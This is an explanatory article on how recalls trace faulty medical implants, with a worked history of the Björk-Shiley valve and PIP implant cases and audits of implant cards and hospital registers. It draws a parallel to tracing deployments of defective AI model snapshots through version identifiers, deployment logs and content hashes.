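# Implant cards, device recalls and the tracing of AI models with a known defect

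## How a recall finds the affected items, for implants and for AI models

A recall is the correction or removal of a product already in use. Once the maker or a regulator has established that the product is faulty, most of the remaining work is finding everyone who has it. For cars or toasters, a public announcement can do much of this because owners can read the label. Patients can't see their implants, and may never have known which model the surgeon chose. So makers mark implants with codes, hospitals copy the codes into their records, and patients go home with an implant card.

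AI developers can face a similar search. For example, a company may release a model that customers build into their products and other companies copy, and some months later a tester may find that it gives dangerous advice in certain situations. The developer then needs to find every place where the model is running. Version names and usage records are much like lot numbers and hospital registers. The device system is older, and regulators have written down exactly how it is supposed to work.

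### The code on the device

The code is the unique device identifier, or UDI. The US rules, published as *Unique Device Identification* (2013) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, divide it into two parts. The device identifier is fixed and mandatory, and identifies a specific version or model and the company that labels it, usually the maker. The production identifier varies and can include the lot number, which all items in a production batch share; the serial number, which belongs to a single item; and the dates of manufacture and expiry. It includes only what also appears on the label, so if a device's label has no serial number, the UDI can identify its lot at most.

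The FDA (2025), the US regulator of medical devices, prints this specimen in its guide to UDI formats:

`(01)51022222233336(11)141231(17)150707(10)A213B1(21)1234`

It uses the same layout as real labels but doesn't belong to a real device. The number in brackets marks the kind of field that follows.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (01)51022222233336 | Device identifier: this labeler, this model |
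| (11)141231 | Date of manufacture: 31 December 2014 |
| (17)150707 | Expiry date: 7 July 2015 |
| (10)A213B1 | Lot number A213B1 |
| (21)1234 | Serial number 1234 |

(According to FDA's *UDI Basics*, the plain print on the label has to give dates in full, as 2014-12-31.)

The last digit of the device identifier, the 6, is a check digit. To calculate it, the first thirteen digits are multiplied by 3 and 1 in turn and the products are added. The check digit is the number that brings this sum, here 64, up to a multiple of ten. A clerk who mistypes any one digit of the identifier therefore gets an error. The lot and serial fields are free text of up to twenty characters with no check digit of their own, so a clerk who types the letter I for the second 1 in A213B1 creates a record that a later search for the lot will miss. Scanning the barcode avoids this. The specimen follows the format of GS1,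 one of three organisations that the FDA has accredited to issue UDIs. The other two use different field markers, so a hospital's software has to handle all three formats.

For tracing, the rules on changing an identifier matter at least as much as its format. Under the eCFR text, a company that changes a device enough to create a new version or model must give it a new device identifier. It may never give a discontinued model's identifier to another device. A company that relabels a device must assign a new identifier and keep a record of how it relates to the old one. Without that record, a recall under the original code would miss the relabeled devices.

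### Cards, hospital records and the European database

The governing law in the European Union is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective* (Mohn and Zehnder, 2023) traces it to the fraud over PIP breast implants and to injuries from metal hips. Article 18 requires the maker of an implant to supply an implant card, and the European Commission's *Factsheet for Manufacturers of Implantable Medical Devices* lists what belongs on it. The maker provides the device's name, type, UDI and serial or lot number, along with the maker's own name, address and website. The hospital fills in the patient's name or ID, the date of implantation, and the hospital's name and address. The card must be the size of a bank card, with letters at least two millimetres high. It carries the whole UDI as a barcode, but only its device identifier must also be printed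 in readable characters.

(The law as Medical Device HQ's *Article 18* reproduces it asks for the "device model", where the factsheet has "type". The change comes from the member states' joint guidance, which takes "model" to mean something like "pacemaker" or "hip implant", since the UDI already covers the model in the strict sense.)

Sutures, staples, dental fillings, screws, plates, pins and several other small implants need no card. Makers also do not have to supply cards retroactively for implants they put on the market under the older European directives.

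The MDCG guidance *Implant Card relating to the application of Article 18 Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2020) gives the card three aims. It should let patients identify their implant and look up information about it, show that they need special care in situations such as security checks, and tell emergency staff about that need. All three uses start with a patient who has the card, whereas a recall starts with a lot number and has to find the patient, so the card is little help. The European Commission notes that, under the Regulation, only the physical card should bear the patient's identity, so the manufacturer has no file of completed cards to search.

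That search needs a register, a record of who holds which item that is kept outside the patient's own papers. Article 27 of the Regulation makes hospitals partly responsible for keeping such records. They must have systems to record the identifiers of implants in class III, the highest risk class (Melvin, 2022, *The European Medical Device Regulation*). Mohn and Zehnder add that a member state may extend this duty to devices in lower classes. A European maker with a defective lot will typically write to the hospitals that bought it, and each hospital then searches its own records.

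The United States has a more direct system, in which the FDA can order manufacturers to track certain devices to the patient. Congress created this power in 1990, after Björk-Shiley heart valves had broken inside patients. It applies to devices whose failure would probably have serious health consequences and to implants meant to stay in the body for more than a year. If the FDA asks, the manufacturer has ten working days to provide the patients' names and addresses, except for patients who have refused to release them.

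Europe also has a central database, EUDAMED, which is only partly in force as of early December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Welcome to the EUDAMED information centre*, four of its six modules became compulsory on 28 May 2026: those for companies, for UDIs and devices, for certificates and for market surveillance. Makers had until 28 November to register devices already on the market, according to *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026), a notice from the Irish regulator, HPRA. The deadline for registering older certificates is 28 May 2027.

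A recall would use the vigilance module most, since makers are to report incidents and corrective actions there, but it is not among the four. The Austrian regulator, BASG, lists it as still under development. Early in 2026 BIVDA, the British trade association for diagnostics, reported that the Commission expected its use to become compulsory from the first quarter of 2027, after an audit. The law may also change. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* described a reform of the European device rules as pending in August 2026.

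Even a finished EUDAMED would not identify the patients who have a recalled implant. One registration covers all units with the same device identifier, as the law firm Osborne Clarke points out. The database can show which model a code refers to and who made it, but hospitals hold the records that link a lot to a patient.

### Four steps and their arithmetic

Any such recall goes through four steps. Someone has to name the faulty set, by model, lot or serial number. Someone has to find who holds the items, then reach those people, and then correct the item, which for an implant may mean surgery, new settings or just closer monitoring. The share of faulty items that the recall corrects is the product of four rates:

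share corrected = named × found × reached × corrected

Each rate is calculated only from the items that passed the previous step. For instance, "found" is the share of the named items whose holder appears in a record, and "reached" is the share of those holders whose address or telephone number still works.

In an invented example, a maker knows the serial numbers of all 10,000 faulty implants, so the first rate is 100%. Hospitals recorded 95% of them, which leaves 9,500. Working contact details exist for 90% of those patients, which leaves 8,550. Of those, 80% respond and have the implant corrected, which is 6,840 people, or 68.4% of the total. The other 3,160 people still have a faulty implant, even though the rate at every step was at least 80%.

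Reports can easily leave out the condition on each rate. If a maker announces an 80% response, the figure is correct for the patients it reached, but a reader who applies it to all 10,000 will overestimate the number of corrected implants by 1,160. The formula also shows where effort would help most. Perfect hospital records would increase the total in this example from 6,840 to 7,200, while raising the response from 80% to 90% would increase it to 7,695. If any rate is zero, the total is zero, so even an excellent register of patients is useless in a recall if nobody recorded which implants they received.

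Forecasts that multiply these rates may overstate the gain from improving the records, because patients who drop out at one step are unlikely to be a random sample. For example, someone whose hospital closed fifteen years ago is probably missing from the records and would have been hard to reach anyway.

Those rates measure completeness, the share of affected items that a search finds. (Machine-learning researchers call this "recall", which is different from a product recall.) A search also has a precision, the share of found items that are affected. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the maker sold 200,000 implants under the same product name, and that the 10,000 faulty ones all come from a few lots containing 12,500 implants in total. This example ignores the losses at later steps.

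| What the search goes by | Implants found | Faulty ones among them | Completeness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | 200,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 5% |
| Lot number | 12,500 | 10,000 | 100% | 80% |
| Serial number | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Lot number, where 30% of records lack it; those records left out | 8,750 | 7,000 | 70% | 80% |
| The same, with those records included | 68,750 | 10,000 | 100% | 15% |

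If a recall identifies implants only by product name, 190,000 people whose implants work will get an alarming letter. A needless recall letter is a nuisance when it concerns a toaster, but it could do real harm when it concerns a heart valve, because the remedy may be another operation with its own risks.

The incomplete register is probably the more realistic case, and there the hospital has to choose. It can contact only the patients whose record shows a bad lot and miss 3,000 faulty implants. Or it can also contact everyone whose lot is unknown, which means 60,000 more people, twenty for each additional faulty implant.

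### The same search for an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers set during training, often hundreds of billions of them. Software converts a user's text into numbers, uses the weights to calculate a result, and converts that result back into text. Copies of the same weights are identical, bit for bit. When the developer trains the model further, the weights change, producing a new version. A snapshot is one fixed version with an identifier, often a name ending in a date, that should never refer to any other version.

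Most companies that build on such a model never hold its weights. Their software sends requests to the developer's machines through an application programming interface (API) and receives the model's output. Each request includes a model name, which may be a snapshot's identifier or an alias that the provider can later point to a newer snapshot. Customers who use an alias get new versions automatically, but they may be unable to work out later which snapshot produced a particular answer.

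A deployment is one place where a model is in use. It includes the snapshot, filters, settings and the system prompt, a standing instruction that the customer's software puts ahead of whatever the user types. A bank's help desk and a homework app can run on the same snapshot and behave quite differently. The deployment log records which snapshot and settings served which customer or request, and when.

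Other developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. Companies called inference hosts run these models and sell access to them. The developer has no log of how these copies are used. Users can also change the weights by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own data. The result is a derived model, and the model it started from is its base model. People also make derived models by merging two models, compressing one so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or training a new one on an older one's outputs. The chain of base models behind a derived model is its lineage.

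All copies of a snapshot share its defects, so a snapshot's identifier works like a lot number. It is arguably more reliable than the lot numbers of most implants, because one weld in a bad lot may crack while another holds, but copying a file introduces no such variation. The eCFR definition of a lot already fits software, since it covers devices of "a single type, model, class, size, composition, or software version" made under essentially the same conditions. For hardware, it is useful to keep the device identifier separate from the lot number, because a design fault affects every unit of the model, while a production fault may affect only one batch. For an AI model, training is both design and production, so one identifier covers both.

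A snapshot has no serial number. Copies of its weights are identical, so an engineer who examines the files can't tell whose copy it is unless the developer altered each recipient's copy slightly to mark it. The closest substitute for a serial number is a separate record for each deployment of who runs the snapshot, where, and with what settings. Even with a perfect system of version names, somebody still has to make this record for every deployment, as a hospital does for every implantation.

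Unlike an implant, a model file can be identified without a label, because anyone can compute its content hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The hash can't be lost, since recomputing it always gives the same result. If the hash of a file on a company's server matches that of the faulty snapshot, the file is the faulty snapshot. A mismatch doesn't show that a model is free of the defect, because saving the same weights in another file format, or fine-tuning them for ten minutes, changes the hash and may well leave the defect in place. A search by hash therefore returns almost no false matches, but it misses many affected copies once people have started to modify the model.

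Copies can also share a defect without all of them showing it. For example, a model might give wrong drug doses only when the system prompt casts it as a nurse, while the same snapshot may do no harm in a video game. Searching by the snapshot's identifier would find every affected deployment but also many unaffected ones, as searching by product name does for implants. The developer would need the settings in the deployment log to narrow the search. If the fault is outside the weights, in a filter or in the software that runs the model, the developer would need to search for deployments that use that filter or software instead of searching by snapshot.

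The later steps differ more. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can replace the snapshot there, which gives every customer the corrected version without a letter or an operation. This doesn't remove answers the faulty snapshot has already given, and to trace those the developer needs logs that go back to the snapshot's first day in service. With downloaded weights, correction depends on the people who run the copies. Suppose a faulty snapshot has 10,000 deployments, 7,000 through the developer's API and 3,000 on other people's machines. The developer corrects all 7,000. Of the other 3,000, it finds 20%, reaches 90% of those, and persuades half of those it reached to switch, which comes to 270. The total is 7,270, or 72.7%, which is a little better than the implant example, but nearly all of the corrections are on the developer's own machines.

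Those numbers are also made up, and the 3,000 is especially generous. An implant maker knows how many units it sold, so it can at least calculate how many it has failed to find. The developer of an open-weight model may have a download count, but one download can supply a thousand servers and another may never be used.

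## The Björk-Shiley heart valve and PIP breast implants

Shiley, a Californian subsidiary of the drug company Pfizer, knew how many convexo-concave heart valves it had sold but had no patient's name for more than half of them. Surgeons implanted the valves from 1978 to 1986. Shiley did not agree to look for the patients until 1990, when many of the addresses in hospital records were out of date.

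### How the valve broke

The valve was a metal ring with a disc that tilted open to let blood through and shut to stop it flowing back. Two metal struts held the disc in place. Shiley changed an older design in the late 1970s to make blood clots less likely, according to Testing Treatments' *Mechanical heart valves*, and in the new version the strut on the outlet side tended to snap. Workers welded this strut's two legs to the ring. If one leg broke, the other could hold the disc for a while and the patient might notice nothing. If both broke, the disc no longer controlled the flow of blood, and the patient could die within minutes or hours.

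Struts had broken in tests before the valve went on sale. The explanation at the time was poor welding, and nobody fully investigated the cause. The FDA accepted this explanation, along with Shiley's assurance that the lower risk of clots would more than make up for any fractures. In 1994 Shiley agreed to pay $10.75 million to settle federal charges that it had lied to win approval (Wall Street Journal, 1994).

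About 84,000 people received about 86,000 of the valves, since some people had two. *The Björk-Shiley Convexo-Concave Heart Valve Experience* (Harrison, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2013) counts 663 reported failures up to 2012. The Wall Street Journal reported 360 deaths and at least 556 fractures by mid-1994. If the same share of the later fractures were fatal, about 430 people would have died by 2012.

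The true toll is probably higher, because the sudden death of a heart patient looks like a heart attack and doctors seldom order an autopsy. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in January 1994 that at least 1,500 valves had broken and 1,000 patients had died. Its estimate was rough and it had been campaigning against the valve for ten years, but the experts who later calculated the fracture rates for a US court also adjusted them upwards for missing reports.

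### The search for the patients

From 1980 Shiley wrote to heart surgeons and cardiologists about the fractures and left them to tell their patients, which some were unwilling to do. In August 1990, after the FDA said it was considering an order, the company agreed to notify patients itself. It hired Medic Alert, a non-profit organisation that supplies medical bracelets and keeps a register of their wearers. Medic Alert was to find 55,000 people, 23,000 of them in North America and most of the others in Europe.

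Shiley supplied implant cards with its valves for hospitals to fill in and send back. But hospitals returned fewer than half, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shiley Heart-Valve Recipients Are Focus of Worldwide Search* (1991), and those cards had the patient's name without an address or telephone number.

Medic Alert therefore had to go through doctors. It wrote to 19,000 cardiologists and heart surgeons and to 475 hospitals, and Shiley offered to pay hospitals to search their archives. About 200 hospitals agreed to help and 15 declined. By late January 1991, five weeks after the public announcement, operators had taken 10,000 calls, and most callers had heard about the valve from the news. The register had 1,500 valve patients, less than 3% of the target.

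Later counts are incomplete. According to the Los Angeles Times' *VA Worried About Possible Heart Valve Suits* (1993), the US Department of Veterans Affairs had implanted 564 of the valves at 24 hospitals, and its inspectors reported in 1993 that it had failed to locate as many as 30% of the patients. The same newspaper gave the figure as 40% the next day. The department was searching only for patients from its own hospitals. A Shiley spokesman said no one was sure how many patients Medic Alert had notified in the worldwide search.

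Shiley couldn't have calculated what share of patients it had found, even with a count of those it notified, because it didn't know how many were still alive. Grunkemeier, Chandler and colleagues (1993) had the same problem when they used the manufacturer's card database to estimate how often the valves broke. The company had a good list of fractures, but nobody had followed the patients, so the researchers had to model how many had died of other causes.

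Patients who were on a list were fairly easy to find again, even decades later. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, which oversaw the settlement of the patients' lawsuit, tried to attract more registrations in 2005 and 2006. According to its *Amended Order Approving Amendment and Distribution* (2015), a mailing to people registered with Medic Alert brought in 281 new registrations, and notices in twenty newspapers brought in ten. In 2015 the settlement's administrator posted 3,454 notices in the United States and Canada. The post office returned 602 of them without a forwarding address, and the administrator found new addresses for 482 of those. It also posted 5,790 notices to other countries, where it had no way to trace anyone whose notice came back.

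President Bush signed the Safe Medical Devices Act, which gave the FDA the power to order tracking, on 28 November 1990, two weeks before Medic Alert announced its search. *The Safe Medical Device Act* (1994) explains that the FDA could also make hospitals track certain devices from receipt, through use in the patient, to disposal. The tracking rule came into force in August 1993 and covered seventeen kinds of implant, including heart valves and breast implants. In the Los Angeles Times' *Makers Must Track All Implants* (1993), an FDA spokeswoman called Shiley "the prime example of why a law like this is needed".

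### What the factory records added

Most of the patients Medic Alert found were better off keeping the valve. In 1991 an FDA official put the average fracture rate at 7 per 10,000 valves a year. Replacing a valve requires open-heart surgery, which carries about a 6% chance of death or serious lasting harm for a healthy 58-year-old at a very good hospital. Blot, Ibrahim and colleagues (2005), in *Twenty-five-year experience with the Björk-Shiley convexoconcave heart valve*, concluded that the risk of replacement is usually far greater than the risk of fracture. A recall in which every patient had the valve replaced would probably have killed more people than it saved.

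But the risk of fracture varied widely around the average. Dutch researchers led by Yolanda van der Graaf had studied the 2,303 people in the Netherlands who received the valve, and found 42 fractures over an average of 6.6 years. For large valves in the mitral position, between the two left chambers of the heart, the risk was about four times what doctors had assumed. The researchers could detect this because they had followed patients, which the manufacturer had not done.

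In April 1992 the head of the FDA's device centre wrote to American doctors about the Dutch results. The FDA's *Important Information on Shiley C-C Valve Fractures* (1992) gives these yearly rates for mitral valves of 29 to 33 mm, in the version sold in the United States:

| When a worker welded the valve | Fractures per 10,000 valves a year |
|---|---|
| Before February 1981 | 25 |
| February 1981 to June 1982 | 109 |
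| After June 1982 | 9 (from earlier data) |

(The letter once prints the end of the dangerous period as June 1981. The other dates in it show that this is a slip, but a clerk who relied on that line would have cleared a year's worth of the worst valves.)

About 2,200 Americans, roughly a tenth of all US patients with the valve, had valves from the dangerous period. A doctor can measure a valve's size on an X-ray, but the weld date was in Shiley's factory records, and a doctor needed the serial number to find it. So the FDA made Shiley send doctors the serial numbers of the valves in that group.

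The next clue was who had welded the valve. Public Citizen's *Need for Renotification to Patients With the Bjork-Shiley Convexo-Concave Valve* (1994), a letter to the FDA, attaches a study from *The Lancet* in which Bas de Mol and colleagues examined 24 valves that Dutch surgeons had removed. No one had seen any sign of a defect before the operations, but seven of the valves had one strut leg broken right through. Shiley could supply production records for 20 of the 24, including all seven broken ones. Welder number 2295 had made ten of the 20, and six of those had a broken leg, compared with one of the ten made by other welders.

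This is a small sample. If the welder made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. Surgeons had operated on many of the patients because their valves were already in a high-risk group, so the 29% rate of half-broken valves can't be applied to all the valves. Factory records can also be false. Public Citizen wrote that welder 2295 had welded the valves "or at least purportedly" done so. Still, two of the seven broken valves belonged to a type that doctors had considered fairly safe, which suggests that size and position alone weren't enough to identify the valves at risk.

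Much larger studies later supported the idea. *Outlet strut fracture of Björk-Shiley convexo concave heart valve* covers 2,977 British patients, 56 of whom had a fracture. The researchers found that the risk depended on the patient's age and the valve's size, and also on the manufacturing period and on how many other valves from the same shop order had broken. (A shop order is a production batch, much like a lot.)

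### Calculating the risk of a single valve

The Ohio court had appointed a panel of cardiologists, surgeons and epidemiologists in 1994 to decide when the settlement should pay for a replacement. Using data on nearly 86,000 valves, the Supervisory Panel (2003) published a formula for the yearly risk of fracture. It starts from a base rate of 0.094% and multiplies this by eight factors. The panel's own example is a man of 50:

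| Factor | Range of multipliers | The example | His multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.00 to 9.60 | 29 mm | 3.99 |
| Position in the heart | 1.00 or 2.51 | Mitral | 2.51 |
| Weld date | 0 to 1.64 | 1983 | 1.00 |
| Welder group | 1.00 or 1.51 | AB | 1.00 |
| Share of other valves in the batch that have broken | 1.00 to 2.35 | 3% | 1.88 |
| Crack or rework at the factory | 1.00 or 1.57 | None | 1.00 |
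| Age | Falls 5.9% for each year over 35 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Sex | 0.46 or 1.00 | Male | 1.00 |

The result is 0.70% a year. The panel also calculated the rate above which a healthy patient would, on average, live longer with the operation than without it. For a 50-year-old man with a mitral valve, that threshold is 0.66%, so he qualifies.

If fewer than 1% of the other valves in his batch had broken, his batch multiplier would drop to 1.00 and his rate to 0.38%. That is well under the threshold, so the advice would be the opposite, even though the man, the valve size and the year are the same.

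A rough sum shows why the threshold lies between the two. The panel estimated the risk of death or serious lasting harm from the operation at 4.9% for a healthy patient of 50. Over twenty years, as the fracture rate falls, the yearly risks add up to about 8.3% for the valve from the bad batch and 4.5% for the valve from the good one. (Twenty years is an arbitrary choice. The sum also ignores other causes of death, and the fact that someone who dies in surgery at 50 loses more years than someone whose valve breaks at 68. The panel's calculation of life expectancy allows for both.)

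Four of the eight factors are manufacturing variables: weld date, welder, batch and rework. Blot and colleagues describe their effects as weaker than those of size and opening angle, the angle to which the disc tilts. (The 70-degree version, which was never sold in the United States, has a base rate more than eight times that of the 60-degree valve.) The manufacturing effects are weaker individually, but multiplied together they could make one valve nineteen times as dangerous as another of the same size in the same position, if valves with the most extreme combinations exist. The manufacturing records could also be completely reassuring, because the panel set the risk at zero for valves welded after April 1984.

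The batch factor is the most interesting of the four for tracing because each reported fracture can raise the estimated risk of every other valve in the batch. A report from a hospital in Utrecht might change the advice to a patient in Leeds, but only if it includes the serial number. An AI developer could refine its estimates in much the same way if failure reports included the model snapshot and settings.

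Patients who had lost their serial number were much worse off. They could prove the size of a mitral valve with an X-ray or an ultrasound scan, but under the 2003 rules this qualified them only if they were under 35 and had received a large valve before April 1984. Anyone who met both conditions in 2003 had been in their mid-teens or younger when they had the operation. The man in the example would not have qualified without his serial number, however bad his batch was. The only other way to qualify was with an X-ray showing that a strut leg had already broken and shifted.

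Scans couldn't reliably replace the records either. The panel paid for research into listening to the valves and imaging the struts, but Harrison and colleagues report that none of the methods was suitable for checking large numbers of patients. A final study at the Cleveland Clinic in 2014 found that its CT technique couldn't detect a fractured valve.

Slow tracing could also take the choice away from patients. As people get older, surgery becomes more dangerous and the valve becomes less likely to break. If it had taken five more years to find the man in the example, his fracture rate would have fallen to 0.52% and the threshold for his age would have risen to 0.81%.

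This precision changed the treatment of relatively few people. The panel knew of 135 patients who had had a valve replaced as a precaution, and 6.7% of them died within 90 days, about twice the death rate it assumed for a healthy patient of 58. Some of the 135 had other illnesses, which the serial number gave no information about. By 2015 fewer than 50 people still qualified for the payment. The great majority of patients who were traced benefited by learning that they should leave the valve alone, and which symptoms meant they had to get to a heart surgeon at once.

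### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for use in the body. French inspectors discovered this in 2010. About 300,000 women in 65 countries had the faulty implants, according to *Recalls of Cardiac Implants in the Last Decade* (Zhang, Kriza and colleagues, 2015).

The method for identifying faulty PIP implants was cruder than the one used for the heart valve. PIP had deceived its inspectors about the gel, so its production records were a poor basis for separating good implants from bad ones, and health authorities treated all of its silicone implants as suspect. A woman could learn whether she was affected from the maker's name alone, without a weld date or batch history.

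Some women couldn't find out whether they had PIP implants. Many had gone to private cosmetic clinics, and the clinic's file was often the only record of which implant the surgeon had used. If the clinic had lost the file or closed, nobody could match the number on the implant's packaging to a patient. In January 2012 the British government said that the National Health Service would remove PIP implants from women whose private clinic no longer existed or refused to help, but a woman first had to know or suspect that she had them.

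A British government review led by Bruce Keogh, then medical director of the NHS in England, criticised the record keeping in 2013 and called for a national register of breast implants. England opened one in 2016. The European Union's rules on implant cards followed in 2017, in a regulation prompted partly by the PIP fraud. Neither the register nor the cards could restore a missing file from 2005. Women whose files were missing had needed a record of their operation kept somewhere other than the clinic, and a more detailed code on the implant wouldn't have helped them.

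## Implant cards and hospital registers: a French trial and the US veterans' hospitals

Women with PIP implants whose clinics had lost their files needed a second copy of the record. Patients can keep such a copy on an implant card, or hospitals can enter every implant in a register that staff can search by model and lot. A card costs almost nothing and is easy to carry, but it is useful in a recall only if the patient can find it. A French trial measured how many patients could find their cards, and an audit of the US veterans' hospitals compared implants with and without a register.

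### The French trial

*Impact of a pharmacist-led implant education service on patient knowledge* (Tortolano, Oubaya and colleagues, 2026) reports on POSTIMP, a trial of 235 adults who received a hip, knee or breast implant at a university hospital in Créteil, near Paris, between June 2020 and June 2021. The idea for the trial came from investigations of a lymphoma linked to breast implants. Doctors often couldn't find out which implant a woman had, and in some cases they couldn't identify it even after removing it because the material had degraded. Surgeons told the French authorities that they routinely gave patients this information, while patients said they hadn't received enough of it.

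Before going home, every patient in the trial got an identification sheet for the implant, a booklet and a talk with a hospital pharmacist. A computer assigned 117 patients to the usual 15-minute talk and 118 to a 30-minute one. In the longer talk, the pharmacist also showed a photograph of the implant model, explained how to report problems, and went through a six-question quiz, correcting wrong answers immediately.

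Six months later, a pharmacist phoned all the patients without knowing which talk each had received. The call included a practical test in which patients had to find their card or form and read out the lot number (for hips and knees) or the serial number (for breast implants).

| Six months after surgery | 15-minute talk | 30-minute talk |
|---|---|---|
| Named the maker, brand or model from memory | 1.7% | 13.6% |
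| Said they had received a card or form | 75.2% | 88.1% |
| Read out the correct lot or serial number | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| – hip and knee patients (lot number) | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| – breast patients (serial number) | 78.9% | 75.0% |
| Knew the date of the operation | 82.1% | 84.7% |
| Knew which hospital had operated | 96.6% | 97.5% |

The longer talk helped patients remember the implant's name (odds ratio 9, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 58), though the size of the effect is uncertain because only two patients in the 15-minute group got it right. But a maker's name is not much use in a recall of one lot. Of the 39 breast patients, 35 had implants from Sebbin, so a woman who remembered that name would still need the number.

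The extra 15 minutes barely changed how many patients could read out that number. In the 30-minute group, 104 patients said they had received a card or form, compared with 88 in the other group, but only two more could read the correct number from it.

Even the 60% figure is probably too high for a real recall. Nearly 30 of the 235 patients had no usable six-month interview, so the researchers used a program to predict their answers from the rest of the data. This is reasonable for comparing two kinds of counselling, but in a recall, someone who doesn't answer the telephone can't read out a lot number. If the predicted answers were right about as often as the real ones, about 123 people actually read out a correct number, or 52% of those who enrolled.

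The conditions were also favourable, since the patients had chosen the day and time of the call and the researchers had excluded anyone with a known memory disorder. Six months is a short time too, given that recalls often come years after the operation. But this was a single hospital, and another might hand out better documents or explain them better.

Breast patients read out the right number more often than hip and knee patients, at 77% against 56% for hip and knee patients combined. The trial didn't assign people to different implants, so the difference could be due to something about the patients, such as their age. But the documents also differed. Breast patients got an implant card, and 38 of the 39 remembered receiving it. Hip and knee patients got a traceability form, and more than a fifth said they had never received one. Among patients who remembered getting a document, the gap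 was much smaller, at 79% for breast patients and 71% for the others. A card the size of a bank card may be harder to lose among the discharge papers.

Patients were much better at remembering facts that would help someone find their hospital file. Almost all knew where the operation took place, and more than 80% knew the date and the surgeon's name. The pharmacists checked the patients' answers about their implants against the hospital's traceability records. If those records are complete, the hospital can find the patients with implants from a bad lot without asking anyone to look for a card.

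The longer talk may be more useful once a recall has reached the patient. In the 30-minute group, 22 patients telephoned the surgical department during the six months, compared with eight in the other group. In the 30-minute group, 78% also knew that they could report a problem themselves, compared with 59% in the other. But Tortolano and colleagues didn't test how patients would respond to a safety alert or record why people had called.

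### What American patients knew about their cards

*Patient perspectives on the need for implanted device information* (Wilson, Reich and colleagues, 2021) describes four focus groups with 24 patients from two American hospitals who had received a heart or blood-vessel implant in the previous six months. None knew that UDIs existed, and two discovered during the discussion that they had one on their card. Some had never received a card and hadn't thought to ask for one. Most assumed the information was somewhere in the health system and a doctor could look it up.

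One participant had just received a recall notice for a 17-year-old Dodge pickup, bought from a private seller, and asked why nobody could do the same for stents. Car makers can send these notices because American states keep records of vehicles and their owners. A similar system for implants would need a central list of patients. But most of the participants didn't want the federal government or insurance companies to have their details, partly because they feared losing their insurance. They were happy for hospitals and doctors to have them, but couldn't agree on who should run a national system.

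The discussions involved only twenty-four people, nearly all of them white, so they cannot show how common these views are. But the participants believed that somebody else was keeping track, which suggests one reason why people might not look after their cards.

### A register for hearts and none for hips

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) runs 172 medical centres in the United States, and about 165,000 of its patients received an implant in fiscal year 2023. In the early 1990s, its parent department struggled to find its patients with Björk-Shiley heart valves. Thirty years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether the VHA could find patients with newer implants.

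For GAO's *Veterans Health Care* (2024), the auditors chose eight device safety issues, mostly recalls. Four concerned cardiac devices such as pacemakers and defibrillators, and four concerned orthopaedic parts such as hip cups and shoulder stems. They asked four medical centres, in Houston, Minneapolis, Loma Linda in California and Lebanon in Pennsylvania, about the patients who had these devices. The centres could generally trace the cardiac devices to individual patients. None could do so effectively for the orthopaedic ones, and neither could the VHA's national surgery office. (Four centres are too few to represent all 172, as GAO acknowledges, but the surgery office is responsible for the whole country.)

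The VHA did have information about the orthopaedic implants in patients' medical records, where staff must enter a description of the device within two days of any implant operation. For cardiac electronic devices, VHA policy also requires staff to enter the patient in a separate national database, which covers about 50,000 devices. Staff of the cardiac device programme regularly check the database for gaps and ask the medical centres to fill them. The VHA had no such rule for hip, knee and shoulder implants, and the surgery office had no database of its own.

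But staff could not quickly search the medical records by implant. An orthopaedic clinician told the auditors that staff would have to pull every file for that type of operation in the relevant period and read each one.

One of the eight recalls covered 8,924 tibial components, the part of an artificial knee that sits on the shin bone, across all the hospitals that bought them. The VHA's yearly figures for patients with knee implants add up to about 60,000 for the fiscal years 2019 to 2023. If any of those patients could have received a recalled part, and reading a file takes ten minutes (an assumption, and probably an optimistic one for old scanned notes), searching the files would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of work for one person.

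Even then, the files might not settle the matter. GAO describes the required entry as including the reference, model and catalogue numbers if available, but does not mention the lot number. Purchase orders are not a reliable substitute, because surgeons often choose the final component during the operation, from a set they and the manufacturer's representative have prepared.

There is a case for tracking cardiac implants first. The FDA put three of the four cardiac recalls in Class I, its most serious category, and all four orthopaedic recalls in Class II. Between January 2012 and June 2023, the VHA's patient safety centre issued six alerts and notices about implants through its main warning system, and none concerned an orthopaedic device. GAO accepted that tracking every implant could be expensive and suggested the VHA identify the most critical ones.

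But an untraced hip could do considerable harm. *Living with a recalled implant* (Bitar, Krupic and colleagues, 2021) reports that surgeons gave about 93,000 patients worldwide the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip, before its maker recalled it in 2010. The hip could release cobalt and chromium into the blood and damage the surrounding tissue, so patients needed regular blood tests and scans even if they felt well. Joint registers, including the British one, had helped to reveal its high complication rate. Cards in patients' wallets could not have done this, because nobody could have used them to compare the failures of different models.

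Between 2017 and 2020, the VHA's patient safety centre asked for money for a register of its own, warning that the VHA had no effective way to make sure it could trace and notify patients after a recall. It then stopped asking because of other priorities.

GAO recommended that the VHA require effective tracking of orthopaedic implants and look for similar gaps in all other specialties. The VHA agreed to both. In April 2025 it said that a team was finalising changes to its implant policy and aimed to finish in September 2025. GAO lists both recommendations as open, and its latest entry on each is that April update. VHA's *Directives*, the official list of its policies, still lists the October 2020 version of the implant policy, and its newest entry dates from 30 September 2025. The VHA therefore missed its target. It had renewed its separate policy for cardiac devices in January 2025.

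An AI developer could have the same difficulty with deployment logs. If it stores them by customer account, with the snapshot's identifier inside each request, it has the information it needs to find the users of a faulty snapshot, but it still has to build a way to search by identifier. It would be better to do this before discovering a fault, and to check regularly that each request actually contains the identifier.

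### How often hospitals record the code

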